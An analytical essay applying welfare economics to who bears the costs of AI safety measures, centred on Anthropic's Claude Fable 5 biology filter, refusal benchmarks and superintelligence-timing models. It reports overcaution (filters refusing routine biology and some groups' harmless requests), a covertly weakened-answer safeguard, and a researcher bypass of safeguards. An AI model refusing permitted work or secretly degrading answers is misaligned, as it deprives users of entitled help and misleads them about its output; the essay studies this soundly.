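# Who Bears the Costs of AI Safety Measures, and How Research Agendas Should Account for Them

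## What it means for a safety measure to have losers

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, with a filter that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, because the full model could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. The filter protects everyone a little, but most of its burden falls on biologists, who could not use the model for their work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected to frustrate legitimate users but went ahead because misuse could be catastrophic.

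AI safety is the study and practice of lowering the risks from artificial intelligence, which range from misuse by criminals to the loss of human control over very capable systems. A safety measure is anything people do to lower those risks, such as a filter on a model, a rule for developers, a delay, or an agreement between companies or states. Many of these measures, like the biology filter, bring a small benefit to each of many people and a heavy loss to a few. Anyone who draws up or judges a safety research agenda has to take a position on whether research should pursue only options that benefit everyone, and welfare economics has most of the vocabulary for discussing that question.

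### Losing, compared with what

Whether anyone loses from a safety measure depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the measure with. We can assign illustrative money values to how well a biologist and her neighbour each do in three situations.

| Situation | Biologist | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| No model released | $10 | $10 |
| Model released without a filter | $15 | $7 |
| Model released with a filter | $12 | $12 |

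The neighbour does badly in the second row because an unfiltered model exposes him to the risk of an engineered pathogen. The biologist faces the same risk, but the model's help with her work more than makes up for it.

The filter leaves the biologist $3 worse off than an unfiltered release would, but $2 better off than no release, so she is a loser only by the first comparison. Both comparisons are possible in the real dispute too. Anthropic says the alternative to its broad filter is a delay of weeks or months for all users, whereas a blocked biologist is more likely to compare herself with a chemist or a programmer who already has the model. Choosing between these baselines requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, or about what people are entitled to. A research agenda should state its choice before naming any losers.

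A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off than the baseline and nobody worse off. Going from no model to a filtered model is a Pareto improvement, since both people go from $10 to $12. Replacing an unfiltered model with a filtered one raises the total from $22 to $24 but leaves one person worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

Few real policies pass a test this strict. Hicks (1939) observed in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that under private enterprise, any ordinary change in economic policy moves prices, which helps one side of the market and hurts the other, so no simple economic reform leaves everyone unharmed. He and the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who also published in 1939, therefore proposed a weaker test. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. In the table, the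 move from an unfiltered to a filtered model passes because the neighbour gains $5 and the biologist loses $3. If the neighbour paid the biologist $4, she would have $16 and he would have $8, and both would be better off than without the filter. The change still passes if he pays her nothing, which leaves her with $12.

Kaldor's own example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in a Palgrave dictionary of economics and law, quotes his view that the economist need only show that compensation is possible; whether the landlords should receive it is a political question. One fault of the test, which Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941, is that it can approve a change and then also approve undoing it. Hicks wrote that reformers had usually paid no compensation, and so progress had accumulated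 "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He did not think that losers should always receive compensation, but he wanted economists to consider every reform together with some way of compensating those it hurt, and to count any output lost through the compensation itself.

### Prospects and outcomes

The table assumes that we know how things will turn out. With AI risk we mostly do not, so a measure can look like a gain for everyone in advance and still produce losers. We judge a measure ex ante by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and ex post by what each person ends up with.

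*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) describes two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger treats them. She must choose one of two medicines for both. The safe medicine leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The risky medicine gives one child full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get either result. Each child's expected value under the risky medicine is half of 1 plus half of 0.65, or 0.825. The risky medicine is therefore better for both children ex ante, but ex post one of them is certain to end up 0.15 below what the safe medicine would have given him.

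Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that the stranger should choose the safe medicine. Suppose she cares especially about whoever ends up worst off. If she knew Bill would be the unlucky one, she would choose the safe medicine for his sake, and she would do the same for Adam if he were the unlucky one. She can work out that she would choose it with full information, however the coin fell, so she should choose it now. The argument depends on her special concern for the worst off, so it will not persuade someone who doesn't share that concern.

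A safety rule can have this structure too. A rule might let developers close off one scientific field, not yet known, as soon as evaluators find that a model has a dangerous ability there. Every scientist might accept that rule in advance, but virologists would still lose if the field turned out to be theirs. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say, however, that the argument has no implications where everyone's outcomes rise and fall together. A catastrophe that killed everyone would come close to that condition, so the argument gives little reason to consider more than people's prospects when valuing a reduction in that risk. The argument has more bearing on the costs of preventing the catastrophe, because those usually fall on only some people.

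### Why safety is in short supply, and who objects to it

People can use a public good without leaving less of it for others, and nobody can shut them out of it. Lower risk from AI comes close to this. If a filter prevents an engineered epidemic, it protects people who never paid for it or heard of it, and protecting one person takes nothing away from another. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws the usual economic conclusion that markets may supply too little safety, because a company bears the costs itself but cannot capture the benefits. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2,000 and is worth $10 to each of 1,000 people. It is worth $10,000 in all, but the developer's own share of the protection is worth only $10, so a developer who considers only that share will not build it.

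Safety work fits the definition of a public good imperfectly. Blomquist and colleagues note that some of it also advances what AI systems can do, so sharing it freely may spread dangerous abilities along with the protection. Access to a model is not a public good, since a company can grant or refuse it user by user. The biology filter restricts that access to provide protection that nobody can be excluded from. Its benefit is therefore hard to trace to anyone in particular, while the people denied access can say exactly what they have lost.

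Whether gains and losses fall on few people or many also affects who speaks up. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even when they are all rational and agree about what they want. Each member receives the benefit whether or not he helped to win it, and in a large group his help makes no visible difference. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson calculates that someone who acts alone for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, while in a group of a million he gets a millionth. Large groups therefore need compulsion, or some reward that goes only to contributors, while small ones can often manage without. By this reasoning, the few who lose from a safety measure will organise more easily than the many who gain from it.

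Olson's evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns committees, a setting very different from national politics. For example, he cites a finding that the subgroups of a large bank that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. He also observes, more relevantly, that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and has most of them as members. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell replied that larger groups also have more resources and more potential contributors. A demonstration needs some minimum number of committed students, and a large university is more likely to have them. Women and Black Americans have built far larger movements in the United States than small constituencies have. The two positions are compatible if collective action depends on a committed minority rather than the typical member. Nearly everyone benefits from AI safety,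 and a few funders, researchers and campaigners can speak for them.

Claude Fable 5 is a small test of Olson's argument. The model also had hidden limits on work to develop frontier language models, and AI researchers objected sharply. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. A small group of losers got a quick response, much as Olson would predict. But safety experts who usually side with the company also objected, so self-interest was not the only motive, and the critics won only disclosure of the limits.

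The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the same idea to classify policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) explains the classification in detail, and *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives the names now commonly used for the four kinds of politics. The table adds an AI safety measure to each.

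| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: a rule that makes model developers, and not the firms that deploy their models, pay for damage | Entrepreneurial politics: the biology filter |
| Costs fall on many | Client politics: access to a less restricted model for vetted laboratories | Majoritarian politics: safety research paid for out of general taxation |

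Under the liability rule, two organised sides oppose each other. Wilson expected such conflicts to end in something like a contract, which both sides then keep trying to renegotiate, often in court. Tax-funded research should cause little conflict, since nobody pays or gains enough to fight over it.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for vetted access to Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable without the full set of restrictions. The approved laboratories gain a great deal, and everyone else faces a slightly higher risk that someone misuses the access. Wilson expected the beneficiaries of such arrangements to keep them out of public view, make entry harder for others, and defend them on grounds such as safety when challenged. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement shows that this has happened, but Wilson's prediction is a reason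 to ask who decides on the applications.

Wilson argued that when a measure burdens a few people and benefits many, as the biology filter does, politicians win support by attacking an evil, preferably one with a company's name attached. Compromising with the few would weaken the moral appeal on which the proposal depends. American car safety laws passed this way in the 1960s despite objections from a well-organised industry, so a small group that stands to lose cannot always block a measure. But this process gives nobody much reason to design the measure to limit that group's losses, and if researchers do not look for a less burdensome version or a form of compensation, perhaps nobody will. Wilson was writing about legislation, however, and a company that filters its own product has some reason to listen to objections because it has customers to keep.

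Gustavsson's main objection is that Wilson does not say whether to measure costs and benefits from existing policy or from no policy at all. Depending on the baseline, a cut in a high Swedish tax rate from 65 to 60 per cent is either a favour to a few or a slightly smaller burden on people who already pay more than most. The table above has the same problem. Vetted access is a benefit to a few if the baseline is a filter that applies to everyone. If the baseline is an unfiltered release, vetted access is a cost to every laboratory that fails the vetting, and it moves to another cell.

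### Researching, recommending and imposing

A laboratory can research a safety measure, an adviser can recommend it, and a company or government can impose it. Only the last of these decisions directly makes people worse off. People who say that a measure "has losers" often don't specify which decision they mean.

Medicine has a clear example of the difference between the last two. In 2009 the United States Preventive Services Task Force decided not to recommend routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because the expected harms for each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out, recommending them would have meant advising women to be screened and taking steps to make screening available, and each woman would still have chosen for herself. They remove that choice from their example of the two children because it would change the moral question.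 A biologist has no such choice when their question is sent to a weaker model.

Research affects people less directly than safety measures do, because studying a measure does not impose it on anyone. Blomquist and colleagues, for example, propose a research agenda on AI safety as a public good and expressly decline to advocate particular policies. Research still uses money and staff that other projects could have had, and it can make a harsh measure easier to impose and so more likely. The measure can also follow the research quickly, since a company may study a filter and switch it on within the same few weeks. But research can also reduce the losses a measure causes. Anthropic reports that further work on its classifier, the program that decides which questions to divert, reduced biology-related diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests.

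The distinction matters for the oldest version of a rule that everyone must benefit. Olson recounts that in 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell recommended that governments normally spend only on things that could win near-unanimous consent under some division of the taxes. Wicksell's rule covers spending that a state imposes on its taxpayers. Anyone who wants to extend it to research needs a further argument, for instance that studying a measure predictably leads to imposing it. They also have to answer the objection that research is often how we find out whether a measure has losers.

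Someone drawing up a research agenda should first find out who bears the burden of each measure and how large that burden is. They should then test whether any of those people fall below a stated baseline, in their prospects or in what they end up with, and where some do, look for compensation or a redesign that makes up the loss. They should wait until then to decide whether to restrict research to measures without losers, because excluding two proposals in fifty is very different from excluding forty. If the agenda still includes measures that leave someone worse off, those measures need to be ranked. A funder can sensibly build a research portfolio (the set of research directions it supports at one time and the share each receives) only after that.

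## Listing who pays for a safeguard

The first step in listing who bears the burdens of a safeguard is to choose a baseline. For a filter, a convenient baseline is the same model released on the same day without the filter. With this baseline, the list will include every burden the filter creates, even though the developer might never have agreed to that release. Anyone who prefers to compare the filter with a delayed release can subtract what each party would have lost by waiting.

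People whose requests a filter blocks are easy to find, because the developer has records of them. People who never use the product are easier to forget. If a filter slows work on a medicine, it harms future patients, most of whom have never heard of the model. Readers of scientific papers can also depend on a model that they don't use themselves. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.8 per cent of papers on language processing since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of all the papers that used such models, a third relied on a version that the provider had since shut down. Those were ordinary retirements, but withdrawing a model as a safety measure would also hinder anyone trying to repeat a published experiment that used it.

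AI systems may belong on the list too. The philosophers Long, Sebo and Sims argued in 2025 that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare, because some safety measures constrain, monitor, deceive or alter AI systems. Doing those things to a being with its own interests would need a justification. Nobody knows whether current systems have such interests, so the list should include a probability that they do, which others can dispute. The possible harm also depends on the measure. Repeatedly deceiving a model in tests seems more likely to harm it than having a separate program intercept a question.

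For each party, we then estimate the number of people affected (*n*), the chance that each of them meets the problem (*p*), how much each then loses (*L*), and the cost of the best way round it (*a*). That last figure includes whatever the workaround fails to replace. People will use the workaround when it costs them less than the loss, so the group's expected loss is roughly

*n* × *p* × (the smaller of *L* and *a*).

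Suppose a filter has a 90 per cent chance of disrupting the work of each of 10,000 biologists. The disruption would cost each one $1,000 if they had no substitute, but another model can do most of the same work, which reduces the loss to $300 in extra trouble and poorer answers. The group's expected loss is 10,000 × 0.9 × $300, or $2.7 million, which is $270 per biologist. If the model has a million users and nobody else loses anything, the average loss is only $2.70 per user. The last step is to put this average next to the figure for the worst-hit group, because a loss of $270 might justify redesigning the filter even though $2.70 is hardly worth anyone's attention.

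### Why averages mislead

Block rates have the same problem. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, 10,000 of them biologists, and each user starts one session a day. The filter blocks 4 per cent of all sessions and 90 per cent of the biologists' sessions.

| | Sessions | Blocked sessions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 31,000 | 3.1% |
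| All users | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 4% |

If the filter blocked biologists as rarely as everyone else, the overall rate would be 3.1 per cent. Blocking biologists almost every time therefore raises the overall rate by less than one percentage point. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and several filters, and is compatible with almost any block rate for biologists.

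The same arithmetic can help someone design a safeguard. Suppose an action costs 100 times as much if several other models have to check it first. A developer that checked every action would lose its customers to cheaper competitors. But if only one action in 1,000 could contribute to a catastrophe, and the developer checks only those, its total costs rise by about 10 per cent (0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099). In general, a safeguard that multiplies the cost of a fraction *f* of actions by *k* multiplies the total cost by 1 + *f*(*k* − 1). Research on very expensive safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even if no company could afford to use them everywhere. But if the developer can't tell exactly which actions are dangerous, and false alarms mean it has to check one in 100, its costs almost double.

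Someone still has to pay the extra 10 per cent. The developer could raise every customer's price by about a tenth. Or it could charge for each checked action. Most customers would then pay nothing extra, but a customer who needed checks on half of their actions would pay about 50 times as much as before. Anyone who proposes such a safeguard should say whose tasks would be checked and how the developer would charge for the checks.

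### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Earlier Anthropic models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it now blocked much more because it worried that well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of this class beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design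 a dangerous virus.

Filters have trouble separating the two kinds of use. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. At launch, the company also had the classifier block many questions that were almost certainly harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. As a result, people who wanted help with a lab result or a biology course could also be switched to the weaker model.

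Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. On 7 August it announced that diversions had fallen by 85 per cent, but this figure is also an average. Patients, students and clinicians gained most from the change, while Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still could not use the model for their research. These researchers had the most to lose and may have gained very little from the change.

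Those limits also apply to the newer Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes some smaller burdens on users. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces anything, including those the biology classifier stops. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false alarms are rarest in the categories where it charges. For business customers, Anthropic now keeps all traffic with these models for 30 days to look for misuse.

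Some biologists can avoid the filter. At launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. In August, it reported enrolling the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos-class models. OpenAI has a similar scheme for institutions that already have a service agreement with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Both schemes are easier to use for researchers at established laboratories than for those working alone, so the people still facing the full restriction may be those with the fewest alternatives.

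We can now fill in the list for the biology filter as it stood after August. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has published most of the numbers.

| Party | How many | Loss to each | How likely | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional biologists and drug developers | Relatively few | Large | High in virology, toxicology and molecular design | Vetted access for some; other models |
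| Patients, clinicians and students with biology questions | Many | Small | Low since August | Rephrase the question or accept a weaker model |
| Future patients | Possibly very many | Unknown | Uncertain | None |
| Anthropic | One company | Lost sales and the cost of building the filter | Near certain | A more precise filter |
| The AI model, if anything can harm it | Unclear | Probably very small | Very low | None |

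Of the groups on the list, future patients could lose the most, and their loss is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic reported at launch that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. If other laboratories could do the same, a safeguard that blocked them would delay some treatments. But clinical trials take up much of drug development, so speeding up one early step tenfold would speed up the whole process by much less.

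Anthropic at first kept its safeguard on frontier AI development hidden. When Fable 5 detected a request about, for example, the infrastructure for training large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer. The company disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company dropped the secrecy a day after the launch, and these requests now go openly to an Opus model.

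That 0.03 per cent understates the harm done by the secret version. People who don't know that an answer is deliberately poor don't know to look for a better tool, and they may build further work on it. The safeguard also affected researchers who received Fable's best answer, because they had reason to doubt it. Making the safeguard visible removed both problems, but the people it covers still can't use Fable for that work.

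### Measuring refusals of legitimate biology

Outsiders can give models test tasks to estimate how likely a biologist is to be refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard in an attached file or dataset. One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein. The agent can discover that the protein is toxic by inspecting its sequence.

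The team ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than hidden hazards. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had considered the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks and the model declined only another 4 per cent. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), and Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly respond to alarming words.

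This is good evidence that filters seriously hinder working biologists. It is weaker evidence that the filters protect nobody, because the team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid words that would set off a filter. They also say that even an ideal system might refuse some of the routine tasks, because these can be misused. Neither they nor the team behind the other benchmark described here tested Fable 5. But they did test Opus 4.8, which initially answered the questions Fable diverted, and found that the Opus models were the strictest of all. A biologist whose question Fable diverted could therefore be refused again by Opus 4.8.

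*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The team gave 52 models 144 harmless biology questions, ten times each, and most of the models answered more than 98 per cent. The main exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.3 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.7 per cent). Most of the questions they refused were about subjects close to dangerous topics. Both were also among the best at refusing a further 398 questions that the team thought no model should answer for the general public.

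The two teams disagree less than their figures suggest, because they count different things as legitimate. Of the 398 questions that models are meant to refuse in BioTIER, 149 concern research that can do either good or harm, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues think that verified scientists should get answers to these, but a model does well on their test by refusing them. Many of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal can also do either good or harm, but there a refusal counts as a loss. Task length also affects the results. If each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of triggering a filter, a 20-step task has a 33 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁰). BioTIER is therefore a better guide to what the general public loses, and BioSecBench-Refusal to what professional biologists lose.

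Marshall and colleagues also found that a filter can be made stricter with little effect on the public. Between their tests in May and July 2026, the share of the 398 risky questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. The change may still have hurt virologists, since some of their ordinary questions are among the 398.

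The most permissive model in the test, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398. A blocked biologist can use a model like that, which reduces her loss, but so can someone who wants to make a weapon, which reduces the filter's benefit. Permissive models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, so neither gets a full replacement.

### Refusals by group, dialect and language

Filters for hateful or politically sensitive material can also harm some groups more than others. Researchers have studied both over-blocking, where a model refuses a harmless request, and under-protection, where it helps with a harmful one. Over-blocking hurts the user, while under-protection often hurts someone else, such as a member of a group the user wants to insult, who may never have used the model.

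*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models with downloadable weights refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. On one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 per cent of harmless requests overall but 16.3 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Protection against abuse was weaker for some other groups. The worst result for any group was from Airavata, a small Indian model, which complied with 9 per cent of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities.

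Across the 21 models, over-blocking and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On another test, Airavata refused 40.7 per cent of harmless requests and complied with 11.7 per cent of harmful ones, while the figures for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8 and 0.16 per cent. The needless refusals that users meet therefore do not always make someone else safer, and a developer with a badly calibrated model may be able to reduce both over-blocking and harmful compliance.

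What users say about themselves can also affect whether a model refuses. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects, changed one word in the user's self-description, and counted any failure to complete the sentence as a refusal. Google's Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a white man. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals on policy grounds. In most of the others, the model gave an evasive reply, such as asking for the full prompt. These replies still fail the user, but a safeguard may not have caused them.

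They also report that refusals almost disappeared when users wrote in African American English or Singlish without describing themselves. They call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts only partly support the idea. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to users who said they were Black, 116 to users who wrote in African American English, and 95 to users who wrote in standard English without describing themselves. Leaving out the self-description seems to explain most of the improvement. Only Singlish, with 16 evasive replies, did clearly better than standard English. The dialect prompts also drew slightly more negative answers, a small sign of under-protection.

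When a request is hateful, a high refusal rate benefits the group it targets. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 hateful requests. Models refused more often when the target was Mexicans, Jews or Muslims than when it was Americans, Canadians or Taoists. Mexicans were therefore among the better-protected nationalities in this study, although someone who saw only the refusal rates might conclude that the models discriminated against them. The study tested GPT-4o and other models of that generation, and newer models may behave differently.

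Speakers of less common languages can have harmless requests blocked and still be poorly protected from harmful content. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, wrote safe and unsafe requests set in African countries and had them translated into ten African languages. They tested guard models, which screen requests for other models. Some, including the Llama Guard models, mostly let harmful requests through, while others were more likely to flag harmless ones. They also found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their reply made little sense. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in these replies, compared with 74.1 in English. Anyone who counts such replies as refusals will think the model is safer than it is, and may try to adjust a filter when the model needs better training in the language. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.6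 Luna, the strongest model they tested, which scored 86.2 in the African languages and 99 in English.

### When a government restricts access

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. A list of the people a safeguard burdens should therefore be based on what happens when a company carries out the rule, because the text of the rule may name only some of them.

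The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. That would mean the suspension prevented little harm, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

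The losses also ended at different times. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, while the company was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

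Programmers still faced disruptions after access returned. To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Common errors

Counting complaints is the easiest way to find the people a safeguard burdens, but it can miss some of them because people differ in how readily they complain and in how many listeners they have. Within about a day, AI researchers got Anthropic to change a safeguard that affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, whereas biologists waited two months for a narrower filter. Part of the difference is technical, since adding a notice is easier than retraining a classifier. But the researchers could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. An undisclosed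 safeguard would produce hardly any complaints, however much it burdened people. Developers should therefore test their filters on the ordinary work of each group instead of waiting for reports.

Usage records leave out people who have given up. In the earlier example of a million users, suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 biologists stop using the model. Sessions fall by 8,000 and blocked sessions by 7,200, so the overall block rate improves from 4 per cent to about 3.3 per cent, even though the filter hasn't changed and the biologists who left are no better off. To find these people, a developer could survey former customers, or compare how many biologists and chemists still use the model.

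A list of costs should also separate transfers from losses to society. Suppose a biologist pays $200 a year for a model that is worth $300 to her. A filter makes it useless for her work, so she switches to a rival that also costs $200 but is worth only $240 to her. Her net gain falls from $100 to $40. The $200 in revenue moves from the first company to the rival, so if the two models cost the same to run, the total loss is $60. Adding the first company's lost $200 would make the filter look more than four times as costly as it is. Anthropic's fees for blocked requests are also partly a transfer, from the user to the company.

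Transfers still belong on the list because they affect who ends up better or worse off. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. If he is right, some of what rival developers lose is competitive advantage that Anthropic gains. That part cancels out in the total, but anyone judging the safeguard should know that the company imposing it may also profit from it.

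## Working out who gains and who loses from a delay

A delay to advanced AI burdens everyone who would have benefited from the technology sooner, while a filter burdens the people whose requests it blocks. How much a delay burdens each person depends on how long they can wait. If a future AI system would lead to a cure for heart failure, a ten-year delay would do very little harm to a healthy 20-year-old, but an 85-year-old may die before the cure arrives. Both also gain from the delay if the extra time makes the system less likely to kill them.

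Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tried to quantify this trade-off. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities, and Bostrom thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing, or else kill everyone. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since 170,000 people already die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In practice, he counts the people alive today.

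### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

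(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. More generally, launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after.

The 97 per cent limit is so high because success would add so many years. Even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. We can apply the same inequality to people with different numbers of years left.

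| Highest acceptable risk | 8 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success adds 20 years | 71% | 33% | 25% |
| Success gives 1,400 years | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and success adds 20 years. Launching raises the first person's life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and cuts the third person's from 60 to 40. Compared with launching, a permanent halt would therefore leave the first person with 6 fewer expected years and the third with 20 more. If success gave everyone 1,400 years, a halt would make both of them worse off at almost any level of risk. People may therefore disagree about who loses from a halt because they disagree about how much superintelligence could do for them.

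Health and wealth affect the limit through the quality terms. If success adds 20 years and also makes each year twice as good, the limit for someone with 40 years left rises from 33 to 67 per cent. Someone who is poor or in pain has more room for such improvement than someone who is already comfortable.

### How long to wait

A delay can also be temporary. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk while people wait, but some of them die before the launch. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, life expectancy with a launch after *t* years is

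*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow. The best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Roughly, it is worth waiting another year as long as this reduces the chance of dying in the launch by more than the chance of dying before it. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

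| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because the work is soon done. Even the best delay can leave a large risk. In the second row, it leaves an almost one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

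The same formula shows how far people's interests diverge. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 20 per cent a year, the best delay is 1.5 years for someone with 8 years left and 9 years for someone with 60 years left. A launch at the older person's date carries a 36 per cent risk of killing them both. Waiting until the younger person's date cuts that risk to 7 per cent, but the older person then has about a two-thirds chance of dying before the launch.

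These figures probably overstate the harm of waiting, because the model keeps each person's chance of dying the same every year. For someone with 40 years left, that chance is 2.5 per cent a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people's risk is low now and rises later. The model therefore has about three times too many deaths during a short delay. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the best delay in the table's 20 per cent row is about 12 years instead of 7.3. The two people in the last paragraph would also want to wait longer, the younger one by much more.

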